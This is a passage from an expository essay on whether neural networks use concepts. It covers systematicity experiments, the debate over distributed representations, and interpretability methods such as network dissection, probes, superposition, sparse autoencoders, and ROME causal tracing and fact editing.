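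In GPT-OSS, such edits succeeded 90.3 per cent of the time on average, over 31 types of edit with 100 trials of each. Given −2 + 3 × −4, the model normally answers −14. When the researchers edited the 3 into an 8, it should have answered −34, and edits of this type succeeded 97.8 per cent of the time. Other edits changed a role but kept the filler. After the model read "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the researchers moved "polite" from the object to the subject, and the model put the sentence into the present tense as though the economists had been polite. Edits of this kind succeeded 98 per cent of the time for adjectives and 89.2 per cent for prepositional phrases such as "behind the tutor".

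This is close to swapping the states for F and G in Evans's small language. It is also much stronger evidence of causal use than Lovering and Pavlick found, although it comes from different networks and tasks.

An edit to "polite" might simply move a word from one numbered position to another, regardless of grammar. The researchers tested this with pairs of sentences in which "popular" moves from the fifth word to the eighth. In one sentence it moves from a phrase attached to the subject to the object, and in the other from the object to a phrase attached to the object. If only position mattered, swapping the edits between the two sentences would make no difference. In the clearest case, the matching edits always worked and the swapped ones never did. In the least clear case, which involved relative clauses and moved the adjective in the opposite direction, the swapped edits still worked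 39 and 61 per cent of the time, compared with 98 and 100 per cent for the matching ones. The model evidently uses both grammatical role and position.

Every token's vector may carry traces of earlier tokens, so a complete edit of "spy" changes the vectors for "spy" and for everything after it. The researchers also tried changing only the vectors at the word itself. This worked nearly as well as the complete edit for swapping one word for another, but much worse for moving a word to a different role. In GPT-OSS, then, information about which word is present has a fairly definite location, while information about the structure of the sentence is spread over many tokens.

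### Fillers and roles that the formula has not seen together

The successful edits do not yet rule out features like "John-agent". A formula with enough dimensions can store a separate vector for each combination of filler and role, so it can fit a network that does the same. In such a network, swapping "spy-as-subject" for "astronaut-as-subject" would work even if the vectors for "spy-as-subject" and "spy-as-object" were unrelated.

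To separate the two possibilities, McCoy and colleagues withheld some combinations while fitting the formula. It might see *scientist* as an object but never as a subject, and then have to produce the vector for a sentence with *scientist* as its subject. It can do this only if the network's vector for the new combination follows from the vectors for the word and the role. (The network itself had no such gap in its training. The test is of how it represents combinations, and not of how it copes with new ones.)

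For comparison, the researchers calculated the accuracy that elimination alone would give. If n fillers remain for n empty places, a random arrangement is right with probability 1/n!, which is one half for two places and one sixth for three. They also built a network that assigned each combination a random vector unrelated to the others. As expected, the formula fitted this network well on combinations already seen and failed completely on new ones.

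The formula usually passed on real networks. It beat the baseline for eleven of the twelve combinations of small network and task, for the full stops in all seven language models (apart from some of their first layers), and for five of the six tasks in GPT-OSS. It often succeeded only with a penalty for using more dimensions than necessary. In the three models used for tuning, the penalty raised accuracy on full stops with five withheld combinations from zero to between 0.86 and 0.90.

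Arithmetic was the exception in GPT-OSS. On the tuning examples with two withheld combinations, the formula reached 0.43 even with the penalty, below the 0.5 that elimination gives. McCoy and colleagues note that noise could cause such a failure. But given this result, the edit from 3 to 8 is no evidence that the model uses a single state for 3 in every position, even though the edit worked nearly every time. The model may have one state for 3 as the second number and an unrelated one for 3 as the third. The evidence of a shared state is much better for "spy" and "polite".

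### Whether the networks implement symbol systems

In interpreting these findings, McCoy and colleagues favour Smolensky's position, which they call limitivism, the view that a network approaches a symbol system in the limit but in practice realises one only approximately. They don't see the findings as a victory for Fodor and Pylyshyn, even though the networks seem to have done well by implementing symbols.

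One of their reasons is that a true symbol system would respond correctly to every edit, but GPT-OSS responded correctly to only 90.3 per cent. This is not very persuasive, because the edits depend on the researchers' hypothesis about the roles. If that hypothesis is slightly wrong, even a perfect symbol system would sometimes respond in unexpected ways.

Their other reason is that, on complicated sentences, the decoders that read full stops did better with vectors from the formula than with the language model's own vectors, even though they had been trained on the model's. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS, accuracy rose from 0.71 to 0.96. The researchers infer that the model's vectors have the symbolic structure in a noisy form, that the decoder learns to rely on this structure, and that the formula supplies a clean copy. This explains the numbers, but the symbolic structure could also be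 exact, and the "noise" could be other information in the same vector. A language model has to predict the next word, so the vector for a full stop presumably also carries information about what may come next, which would hinder a decoder that only has to recover the sentence.

If the structure is approximate, the earlier suggestion that causal systematicity comes in degrees applies directly to language models. If the structure is exact but the vector also encodes other things, the concept itself may be sharp but difficult to separate from them.

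McCoy and colleagues chose tasks that a simple symbolic program could do perfectly, and they supplied the role schemes themselves. Their results show what kind of structure these networks use for such tasks, but not how a network builds that structure or whether it uses anything similar where the relevant concepts are vague.

### Lake and Baroni's network

Two months earlier, *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) reached a much less favourable conclusion about a different network. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni had presented that network in *Nature* in 2023 as an answer to the systematicity argument.

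Lake and Baroni's method, meta-learning for compositionality, trains a transformer (the design behind most language models) on many puzzles, each with its own small artificial language. Some words stand for coloured discs and others for operations on them. If "fep" means a blue disc, "fep blicket" means three blue discs, and "kiki" means a green disc, someone who sees these examples should be able to work out that "kiki blicket" means three green discs. The network receives the examples and the question together as one input. When it is later tested on a new language, its weights stay fixed, so it has to infer the rules from the examples in the input.

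Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the version with the best reported performance. They kept the examples that Lake and Baroni had used for evaluation, generated 100 new questions at random, and tried each with every assignment of words to colours. The network was right under every assignment for 51 questions, under only some assignments for 24, and under none for 25.

In one of the failures, the question was very similar to one that the network could answer. With English words in place of the invented ones, it has the form "red surround blue after blue thrice". "Surround" places the first colour on both sides of the second, and "after" puts what follows it first, so the answer is three blue discs followed by red, blue, red. The network had succeeded when Lake and Baroni tested the same pattern with blue as all three colours. With red as the first colour, it gave the intended answer in 46 per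 cent of cases, or 64 per cent when the examples came in shuffled order. If answers that fit a second reading of the sentence are also counted as correct, these figures rise to 70 and 86 per cent.

This question always includes one new colour, which the network has seen only on its own and never with an operation. Accuracy was 62 per cent when the new colour was green and 16 per cent when it was yellow. A system that had separated the operation from its arguments would be equally accurate whichever colour was new.

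The third group of failures concerned the rules. In training, no operation had produced fewer than two discs or more than eight. The researchers changed "thrice" into "repeat n times" and found that the network could not learn to repeat a disc nine times, or even once. It couldn't copy an answer of that length even when the answer was already in its input. The researchers also trained new versions without any rules that repeat a disc four times. These versions did not reliably learn four repetitions from examples, although they had been trained on three and five.

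In an earlier critique, *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) questioned how new the test languages were. They found that 179 of the 200 validation puzzles used a combination of rules that had already occurred in training, ignoring which words and colours stood for what. The network could have done well on these by recognising a familiar combination. Even so, its success rates on its three worst puzzles were 41, 52 and 54 per cent.

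Lake and Baroni's network may have an inner state for repetition, but only relative to a narrow range of tasks. Goodale and Mascarenhas did not examine the network's inner states, so their evidence doesn't determine whether it has one state that works for two to eight discs or a separate one for each number. The network's failure at four discs suggests separate states, at least in the versions trained without four. They also did not test people on their new questions. They strongly suspect that people would do better, and it is hard to disagree in the case of repeating a disc nine times.

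### Whether good behaviour would have been enough

Goodale and Mascarenhas argue that Lake and Baroni would not have answered Fodor and Pylyshyn even if their network had made no mistakes. In a language with only four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb, a list of the four would give perfect behaviour, and may well be the most efficient arrangement for so small a language. Suppose every mind that speaks this language has all four sentences and no others. An analysis into a, b and R explains why, but a list does not, because nothing prevents a list from having three entries.

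Goodale and Mascarenhas concede that symbolic theories get systematicity only "by default". A programmer can write a grammar in which a may stand first but never second, and the resulting symbolic system is punctate. But they argue that the programmer would have to add this restriction deliberately, whereas a network has no built-in tendency to represent a, b and R separately at all. Their argument is therefore about which theory explains systematicity more naturally, and does not settle what a given trained network contains.

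### Where the two 2026 papers conflict

The two papers mostly answer different questions, though they seem to contradict each other. McCoy and colleagues studied how networks represent inputs they handle well, while Goodale and Mascarenhas studied how a network behaves on inputs unlike those in its training. A network can have well-structured representations for familiar combinations and still fail on new ones. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge this, citing work from 2020 in which networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often made errors when it was an object.

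They also suggest how this could happen. In word2vec, an older system that stores one vector per word, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". The system is a look-up table, so the pattern comes only from training. If "queen" had never occurred in the training text, its vector would not fit the pattern, however well the others did.

The papers also do not conflict over what networks have by default. McCoy and colleagues found role-and-filler structure after training, but they do not claim that a network must develop it, and they leave the question of how it arises to future work. The structure appeared in every design they tried, which suggests a regularity that still needs the explanation Goodale and Mascarenhas want.

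They do conflict over a broader claim. Goodale and Mascarenhas conclude that current generic networks, without built-in symbolic constraints, neither behave systematically nor explain how systematicity could be fundamental to minds. Their experiments cover one small transformer and some retrained variants, which is limited evidence for the claim about behaviour. GPT-OSS, which is also a generic network, turned sentences with many different structures into the passive with 94 per cent accuracy. The claim about explanation is too strong if it means that nothing inside such a network can explain its systematic behaviour. If GPT-OSS represents "spy" with the same vector as subject and as object, and edits to that vector change its answers accordingly, this partly explains why it can handle both "the spy helped the poet" and "the poet helped the spy".

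It does not explain why all minds are like that, but the question of tacit use doesn't require such an explanation. The claim that GPT-OSS uses a concept is about one trained network, and it can be true even if another network with the same design, trained on other text, would have ended up with a list.

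## Evidence from reading a network's activations

Few networks are trained on tasks built from known concepts, so researchers often start by recording activations and looking for a part of the network that corresponds to the concept they have in mind. The part might be a single hidden unit or a cluster of activation vectors that lie close together. It might be a direction in activation space, with activation vectors lying further along it the more clearly the concept applies, or a subspace, which combines several directions. It might also be a learned feature, which is a direction that an algorithm finds without being given a list of concepts. According to a well-known argument, some networks have no separate part that corresponds to a concept.

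### Sixteen propositions in four hidden units

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, trained a small network, Network A, to classify sixteen propositions, such as "Dogs have fur", as true or false. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They trained it until its output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly classified two propositions outside its training set, "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false.

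Ramsey, Stich and Garon compared Network A with a semantic network, an older model of memory in which each proposition has its own node, so deleting a node removes only that proposition. In Network A, every answer depends on many weights and hidden units, and each weight contributes to many answers. They concluded that no part of the network stores "Dogs have fur", and that it makes no sense to ask whether a representation of that proposition helped cause a given answer. They also trained Network B on the same sixteen propositions and one more. Its weights differed from Network A's in many places, and no particular difference corresponded to the extra proposition.

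This comparison is weaker than it looks, because networks trained on identical examples usually end up with quite different weights, depending on their random starting weights and the order of the examples. So some of the differences between A and B may have nothing to do with the seventeenth proposition.

The argument was about human belief. Suppose Inspector Clouseau hears that the butler spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, and infers that the butler is lying. Either belief would support the inference, and common sense allows that he used one and not the other. If human memory works like Network A, there is no fact about which belief he used. Ramsey, Stich and Garon thought that beliefs, as people ordinarily conceive of them, would then not exist.

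### Replies and rejoinders

Gary Cottrell, Adrian Cussins and others suggested looking at activations instead of weights. When Network A received "Dogs have fur", its hidden units had the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. These four numbers define a point in four-dimensional space. Each proposition has its own point, which could be the discrete state that seemed to be missing.

Ramsey, Stich and Garon answered that beliefs last longer than activation patterns. People believe that kangaroos are marsupials even when they are not thinking about kangaroos, but an activation pattern exists only while the network is processing the relevant input. Other critics proposed that the belief is the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and his colleagues replied that these dispositions cannot act separately, because nothing in the network determines whether its disposition towards one proposition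 contributed to its response to another.

The requirement that a state last has little force against concepts. A state that plays the role of a concept can be expected to come and go, since it only has to be present when the concept is in use. Finding a separate point in four-dimensional space for each proposition is not enough to show that a network has such states, because a list would also give each proposition its own state. "Dogs have fur" and "Dogs have paws" have different points, but that alone does not give them a shared state for dogs.

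In *Do True Believers Exist?*, Stich describes a different reply by the philosopher Andy Clark. On Clark's view, a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. Someone who sees a car crash and dials 999 would not have dialled without believing that there had been a crash, but would have dialled without believing that cats have fur. This test doesn't require a separate part for each belief. Stich objected that Clouseau might have relied on his belief about the train but, without it, might have fallen back on his belief about the hotel and drawn the same conclusion. The test would then wrongly imply that the belief about the train did not cause his conclusion. Switching off part of a network to see what it does has the same problem if another part can take over.

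Clark also replied to Davies, as reported in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism* (Stich, 1994). He argued that when people credit someone with a concept, they are crediting them with a collection of skills, which need not share a mechanism. That may be right about everyday talk. But if saying that a network uses a concept means only that it has such a collection of skills, we learn almost nothing about the inside of the network, and the same could be true of a good enough look-up table.

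In *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, Egan (1995) argues that a state spread over many units can still have a causal role. It can also have a distinct function without being a distinct component, much as the gene for sickle cell anaemia has a distinct role in genetics although the chemical structure behind it may have none in biochemistry. Egan cites a simple distributed network by Forster and Saidel in which a single representation can be added or deleted. Ramsey, Stich and Garon had conceded that finding such a hidden code in networks like theirs would seriously undermine their argument, though they thought their critics had to show that one was likely. Their argument therefore establishes that casual inspection of the weights doesn't reveal separable states, but better methods might.

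### Clusters of activation vectors

Cluster analysis is one method of reading a network's activations. Sejnowski and Rosenberg used it to find that NETtalk, their pronunciation network, separated vowels from consonants. They paired each activation vector with its nearest neighbour, grouped the pairs with their nearest pairs, and continued until they had a tree whose broadest division was between the two kinds of sound.

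In the 1994 review, Stich complained that Clark and other advocates of neural networks constantly discussed representation without explaining which parts of a network represent something, when they begin to do so, or how they could misrepresent it. Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, offers an answer to most of these questions. Shea (2007), in *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*, also argues that one should first settle what kind of thing in a network bears content. Shea proposes that clusters do.

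Trained networks often classify new examples correctly. A new example may produce an activation vector that matches none of the earlier ones exactly, but the vector often falls into an existing cluster. If it does so because the example shares a task-relevant property with the training examples in that cluster, that explains why the network classifies it correctly. On this account, a cluster represents the task-relevant property that its training examples share and that distinguishes them from those in other clusters. Misrepresentation is then possible, because a new example without the property may still produce a vector in the cluster.

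A network by Jeffrey Elman that predicted the next word in a text fits the proposal. Its activation vector for a word depended so heavily on context that every occurrence of the word had a different vector. The vectors still formed clusters for nouns and verbs, and the nouns divided further into animate and inanimate ones, although the inputs were arbitrary codes without grammatical labels. In this network, a region of activation space stands for "noun" rather than a single vector, which would be representational consistency in its looser form.

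Shea chose closeness because, whatever the weights, nearby vectors are similar inputs to the next layer. The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, since the next layer may magnify a small distance and ignore a large one. Suppose that a layer has two hidden units and that the next unit receives 10h₁ from it, with no contribution from h₂:

| Activation vector (h₁, h₂) | Distance from the first vector | Input to the next unit |
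|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.1) | 0 | 2 |
| (0.2, 0.9) | 0.8 | 2 |
| (0.5, 0.1) | 0.3 | 5 |

Cluster analysis would group the first vector with the third, but the next unit responds to it exactly as it does to the second. Shea allows for finer clusters where differences within a cluster affect later processing, but finding out whether they do requires looking beyond that layer's activations. The analyst must also choose how finely to divide the tree, and that choice determines whether the network counts as having a state for nouns or only states for several kinds of noun.

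Shea also states that a cluster amounts to a complete claim about the current input, such as "this is a vowel", without separate parts for the thing and the property. He adds that the theory does not cover conceptual thought. A cluster could still play the role of "vowel" in a network that only pronounces words, but it would be a poor candidate for the kind of part that McCoy and colleagues swapped in and out of sentences.

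### Single units in image networks

In the 2010s, many researchers who studied image networks hoped to find concepts in individual units. The best-known attempt was network dissection, which David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017. They used photographs in which the regions showing particular things, such as wheels or grass, were already marked. For each channel (a set of units that apply the same weights at different places in the image) they found where it was most active, and compared that area with the marked region. Their score, the intersection over union, was

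IoU = area in both regions / area in at least one of them.

A unit counted as a detector for a concept if its score was above 0.04. If the two regions each cover 100 pixels, a score of 0.04 means they share about 8 pixels, and a score of 0.30 means they share about 46.

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, found these results unimpressive. Even the best units that Bau and colleagues displayed scored only about 0.30. In ResNet, the network with the most detectors, only a small fraction of units passed the threshold for any concept, and only about a quarter of the concepts matched any unit. Some concepts matched many units, up to 37 for "airplane". But the matches were better than chance. When Bau and colleagues rotated the activation space so that each new axis mixed several units, the alignment with human concepts worsened. Individual units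 in these networks therefore have some special connection with concepts, though usually a loose one.

Another method, feature visualisation, starts from an image and adjusts its pixels to make a chosen unit as active as possible. In one case, three runs on a single unit produced images resembling cat heads, car fronts and bee bodies. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated things. Freiesleben doubts that images so unlike ordinary photographs are good evidence of any meaning, since people tend to see in them what they hope to find.

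Other studies measured selectivity, which is how differently a unit responds to different classes of image. In 2020, Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos added a term to the training objective that could encourage or discourage selectivity. Discouraging it sometimes made a network more accurate, while encouraging it made the network less accurate. Networks evidently don't need highly selective units to classify well, but a particular network may still use the selective units it has.

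Freiesleben counts a part of a network as representing a concept only if it is active when the concept applies, and removing or altering it removes or changes the concept's role in the network's predictions. Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts and some that people do not use, but do not represent the human ones in individual units. This fits the evidence well as a description of typical image networks, but unit 8 in Berkeley's logic network shows that it is too strong as a universal claim. One of the supporting arguments is also doubtful. Removing single units usually did little harm, and Freiesleben infers from this that removing all 37 airplane units would probably do little too. But if the units back one another up, the network could do without any one of them and still need the group.

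Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, points out that even a higher score would not show which feature of an image a unit responds to. In a network trained to recognise airfields and hangars, a unit that is active where there is an airplane may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars, which appears in the same part of the picture. Räz connects this with Quine's argument that the same observations can fit several interpretations of what a word refers to. Network dissection also has a fixed list of concepts, so the best match on the list may still be wrong. Räz recommends combining several methods and using synthetic images, in which researchers can vary the airplane and the shiny tube separately. Freiesleben counts Räz among those who find the evidence for single-unit concepts convincing, but Räz holds in the review that concepts have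 distributed representations, sometimes spread over several layers.

### Linear probes

A probe can look for a concept across a whole layer. The usual kind is linear. Given an activation vector h, it calculates

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here w · h is the weighted sum w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the concept applies. Researchers record vectors for examples with and without the concept, fit w and b to most of them, and test the probe on the rest. The weights w define a direction in activation space. In 2018, Been Kim and colleagues used such directions in a method called testing with concept activation vectors, which measures how strongly a concept is associated with a class in a given layer. According to Räz, they found that simple concepts such as colours were easy to read in early layers, while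 complex ones such as gender became easier to read in later layers.

A probe's training examples determine which direction it finds. Freiesleben points out that if basketballs are the only orange objects in those examples, a probe for "basketball" may have learned to detect orange objects instead.

A probe can also succeed by memorising. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this called a control task. Suppose a probe reads parts of speech from a language model. The researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random label and trains a second probe of the same design to predict these labels. The model cannot have learned an arbitrary labelling, so if the second probe does well on new sentences, it must have memorised which label goes with which word. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between the two accuracies the probe's selectivity. If the first probe had 97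 per cent accuracy on parts of speech, it would be poor evidence about the model if the second had 95 per cent on random labels, but much better evidence if the second had 60 per cent.

Passing this check does not show that the network uses what the probe reads. Let x₁ measure how pointy an animal's ears are and x₂ how bright the background is. Leaving aside the step that turns negative sums into zero, consider this small network:

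h₁ = x₁ + x₂

h₂ = x₁ − x₂

output = h₁ + h₂ = 2x₁

A linear probe can recover the brightness exactly, because x₂ = (h₁ − h₂)/2. The probe needs only two weights, so it has almost no capacity to memorise. Both hidden units affect the output, but the brightness has no effect on it because its two contributions cancel. Information often survives in the activations because it was in the input and nothing removed it. This is why Lovering and Pavlick needed a causal test as well as their probes.

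### More features than dimensions

A probe's failure can mislead too. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, survey work on superposition, here in the specific sense that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Their simplest example stores two features in one number. Let f₁ be 1 when a photograph contains a cat and 0 otherwise, let f₂ do the same for cars, and let the unit's activation be

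h = f₁ − f₂.

A positive value means a cat, a negative value means a car, and zero usually means neither. The only ambiguous case is a photograph with both, which also gives zero. If each feature is present independently with probability p, both appear with probability p².

How accurately one can read the features from h depends on the decoder, the procedure that recovers them. R² is the share of a feature's variation that a decoder accounts for, so 1 is perfect. A decoder that treats positive and negative values separately achieves R² = 1 − p/(1 − p), or about 0.95 when p is 0.05. The best purely linear decoder achieves only 0.5, however rare the features are. A researcher who relied on a linear probe might therefore conclude that the unit carried little information about "cat", when it carried almost all of it.

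The same example shows why training might produce this arrangement. If the unit represented only cats and the output for cars was always "absent", that output would be wrong in a fraction p of photographs, or 5 per cent. Storing both features leads to two errors whenever a cat and a car appear together, which gives an expected 2p² errors per photograph, or 0.005. That is a tenth as many, so sharing the unit reduces errors when features seldom occur together.

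In larger layers the features can have directions that are nearly at right angles. For d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, at least one pair must have an overlap (the size of their dot product) of

√((d − m) / (m(d − 1)))

or more. With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions this comes to only about 0.03, so the bound by itself permits a great deal of crowding with little interference between any two features.

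Superposition would explain polysemantic units, but Shi and colleagues warn that we can't infer superposition from polysemantic units. Suppose that, across two hidden units, "cat" has the direction (1, 1) and "car" has the direction (1, −1). Both units respond to both concepts, but the directions are at right angles and a linear probe can separate them perfectly. Each concept is located in a direction rather than in a single unit. Much of the evidence against single-unit concepts is therefore compatible with concepts that are well localised as directions.

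### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only the concepts that a researcher thinks to test. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller-purpose network that searches for directions without a list. It converts an activation vector x into a long list of numbers f(x), called latents, most of which should be zero for any given input. It then adds up one direction per active latent, in proportion to its value, to produce a reconstruction x̂. Training minimises

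‖x − x̂‖² + λ · sparsity(f(x)),

where the first term is the error in the reconstruction, the second is a penalty for using many latents at once, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate each latent and try to describe what they have in common.

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that only the reconstruction term in a sparse autoencoder's training loss is directly tied to the behaviour of the model under study. The sparsity penalty favours short descriptions, and the shortest description may not use the model's own concepts. One result is feature absorption. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a latent for female names that is active for "Mary" and "Jane" but not for "Lily", because another latent specialises in "Lily".

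A small calculation shows why training favours this. Suppose a language model adds a direction u to its activation vector for every female name, and also adds a perpendicular direction v when the name is Lily.

| Name | Model's vector | Active latents if their directions are u and v | Active latents if their directions are u and u + v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | u | 1 | 1 |
| Lily | u + v | 2 | 1 |

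Both sets of latents reconstruct both vectors perfectly, but the second set has a lower penalty because it needs fewer active latents. The latent for u then does not activate for Lily. The model still uses u for Lily just as it does for Mary, so the exception comes from the autoencoder in this case.

Feature splitting has a similar cause. Instead of one latent for punctuation marks, the autoencoder may have separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks. If the model represents a comma as "punctuation" plus "comma", using one combined latent is again sparser than using two. According to the 2025 paper, the missing general category may be the one that matters to the model's behaviour. *Tree SAE* reports that enlarging the autoencoder makes splitting worse.

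*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines both effects in terms of sets of inputs. Write θ for the set on which a broad latent is active. Splitting replaces it with narrower latents whose sets θ₁, θ₂, … hardly overlap and together make up approximately θ. Absorption involves a narrow concept C₁ that lies inside a broad one C₂, and occurs when

μ(C₁ ∩ θ₂ᶜ) > 0,

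where θ₂ᶜ contains the inputs on which the latent for the broad concept is inactive, and μ measures how much of the data a set covers. In the example, some of the Lilies fall outside the latent for female names. The definition is very strict, since a single kind of missed Lily is enough, and it does not distinguish a gap that a "Lily" latent has filled from an ordinary mistake.

A latent can also be too broad: when two things often occur together, one latent may stand for the combination. Leask and colleagues (2025) found that many latents could be broken down into mixtures of a smaller number of "meta-latents", so a latent is not always a basic unit of meaning. Several recent designs try to fix these faults. *C²R* (2026) treats splitting and absorption as two forms of one problem, in which a single feature spreads over several latents, and penalises this during training. *Tree SAE* arranges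 features in a hierarchy, so that a general latent and a specific one can coexist.

Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues, who restricted sparse autoencoders so that their directions barely moved from their random starting points. These autoencoders did nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. A latent may therefore not correspond to anything the model learned as a unit, even if people can describe it and it reconstructs activations well together with its neighbours.

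Sparse autoencoders remain useful for finding candidate concepts that nobody would have thought to probe for. But whether an autoencoder has a latent for "punctuation" or only for "comma" and "full stop" partly depends on the number of latents and the sparsity coefficient λ, much as the groups in hierarchical cluster analysis depend on where one cuts the tree. The autoencoder's division is therefore weak evidence of which of these concepts the model uses.

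### How far observation can go

Shi and colleagues distinguish six claims that one might make about a feature.

| Claim | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| The layer carries information about the feature | Some decoder does better than a guess made without the activations |
| The feature is accessible | A stated kind of decoder recovers it to a stated accuracy |
| Its direction is known | The method recovers the direction that the network itself uses to encode it |
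| A reconstruction can stand in for the activations | The network behaves the same with the reconstruction in their place |
| The feature affects behaviour | Changing it changes the output by the route claimed |
| The explanation is faithful | It predicts the results of changes that it was not fitted to |

Observation can establish the first two claims. It can also establish the third when the true directions are known, as in artificial test cases, or when strong assumptions about how the network stores its features are defensible. The last three require an intervention.

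Reading a network's activations helps researchers localise a concept. They can find the layer at which it first becomes readable, show that no single unit tracks it, and check whether a direction found with one set of examples also works on another. This locates some information about the concept, but a mechanism that uses that information may be elsewhere, and no analysis of one layer's activations can show where.

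If we copy a trained image network and change only the weights after a certain layer, the two networks will have identical activations at that layer for every image. So they will have the same selective units, clusters and probe accuracies there, and a sparse autoencoder trained on one will fit the other equally well. But the original may classify an animal as a cat because of its ears, while the ears may have no effect on the copy's classification.

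Recording the later layers too would distinguish these two networks, but it would not always identify the cause of an answer. If pointy ears and slitted pupils always go together in the photographs, the network will have states for both whenever it answers "cat". The weights contain the missing information. In the network with ears and brightness, it is clear from the formulas that the brightness cancels out. In a network with dozens of layers, we would have to calculate what the output would have been if one activation had been different, and it is usually easier to change the activation and run the network.

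## Evidence from changing activations and weights

The most direct way to find out whether a network uses an internal state is to change the state and check whether the output changes. If a mechanism is the causal common factor for a concept, changing it should alter every answer that involves the concept and no others, as Evans predicted for the ten sentences with F. Researchers can replace activations while the network processes one input, which leaves the network unchanged, or alter the weights, which changes how it processes every later input. The best-known experiments did both to find and rewrite single facts in language models.

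### Tracing a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, studied GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by present standards. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", it answers "Seattle". Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers record its activation vector at every token and layer.
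2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". The model loses track of what the sentence is about and usually gets the city wrong.
3. In the restoration run, they add the noise again but put one recorded vector back, at a chosen token and layer. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

If restoring a single vector brings "Seattle" back, that vector carried information that leads to the answer. With P for the probability of the right answer, the method measures

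total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted).

Over 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points, an unexpectedly strong effect so early. Restoring vectors in the final layers at the end of the prompt also had strong effects, as expected, because the model's answer comes from there.

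In each layer of the model, attention adds information from earlier tokens to a token's vector, and a feedforward layer adds a second contribution. At the last token of the subject, the feedforward contributions accounted for up to 6.6 points and the attention contributions for 1.6. The researchers then restored vectors while holding the feedforward contributions at their corrupted values. Restoring vectors from the lowest layers no longer had an effect, so these vectors evidently work through the feedforward layers above them.

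Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle feedforward layers retrieve properties of the subject as the model processes the end of the subject's name, and that attention later copies this information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well.

### Rewriting a fact

If this is right, it should be possible to move the Space Needle to Paris by changing one feedforward layer. Meng and colleagues treated the layer's second weight matrix, W, as a memory that turns keys into values. A key k is a vector that identifies the subject, and the value Wk is what the layer contributes in response. Their method, rank-one model editing or ROME, has three steps:

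1. Find the key. The model reads the subject's name after various random texts, and the researchers average the activations inside the feedforward layer at the name's last token.
2. Find the new value. An algorithm searches for a vector v that makes the model answer "Paris" when v replaces the layer's output at that token. The search also penalises changes in how the model completes "The Space Needle is a", so that the tower remains a tower.
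3. Change the weights so that the layer turns k into v.

The new matrix is

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk),

where C describes how keys typically overlap in a sample of Wikipedia text. The added part has rank one, meaning that it is the product of a single column and a single row. Leaving C aside, the layer's response to some other key q changes by

(v − Wk) × (k · q) / (k · k),

so the edit affects another subject in proportion to the overlap between the two keys. Suppose that the value (1, 0) leads to "Seattle", that (0, 1) leads to "Paris", and that W initially leaves every key unchanged:

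| Subject | Key | Value before the edit | Value after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Needle | (1, 0) | (1, 0), Seattle | (0, 1), Paris |
| Louvre | (0, 1) | (0, 1), Paris | (0, 1), Paris |
| Pike Place Market | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6), mostly Seattle | (0, 1.4), Paris |

The edit changes the Space Needle's stored location to Paris and leaves the Louvre's unchanged, but it also changes Pike Place Market's location from Seattle to Paris because the market's key is similar to the Space Needle's. The factor C in the full formula is meant to limit such interference.

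Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements that they compiled. They measured how often the edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, both for the original prompt and for paraphrases. They also checked neighbouring subjects, for which the old answer is true and should still be more probable. In the table, fine-tuning means ordinary further training of one layer on the new statement.

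| Model | New answer wins, original prompt (%) | New answer wins, paraphrases (%) | True answer wins, neighbouring subjects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |

Fine-tuning inserts the new fact and generalises to paraphrases about as well as ROME, but it ruins most of the answers about neighbouring subjects, as the last column shows. ROME's effects also went beyond single words. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that Curie had worked with "a fellow physician", while it placed the physicist Robert Millikan in astronomy, as it had before the edit.

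### Common factors for facts

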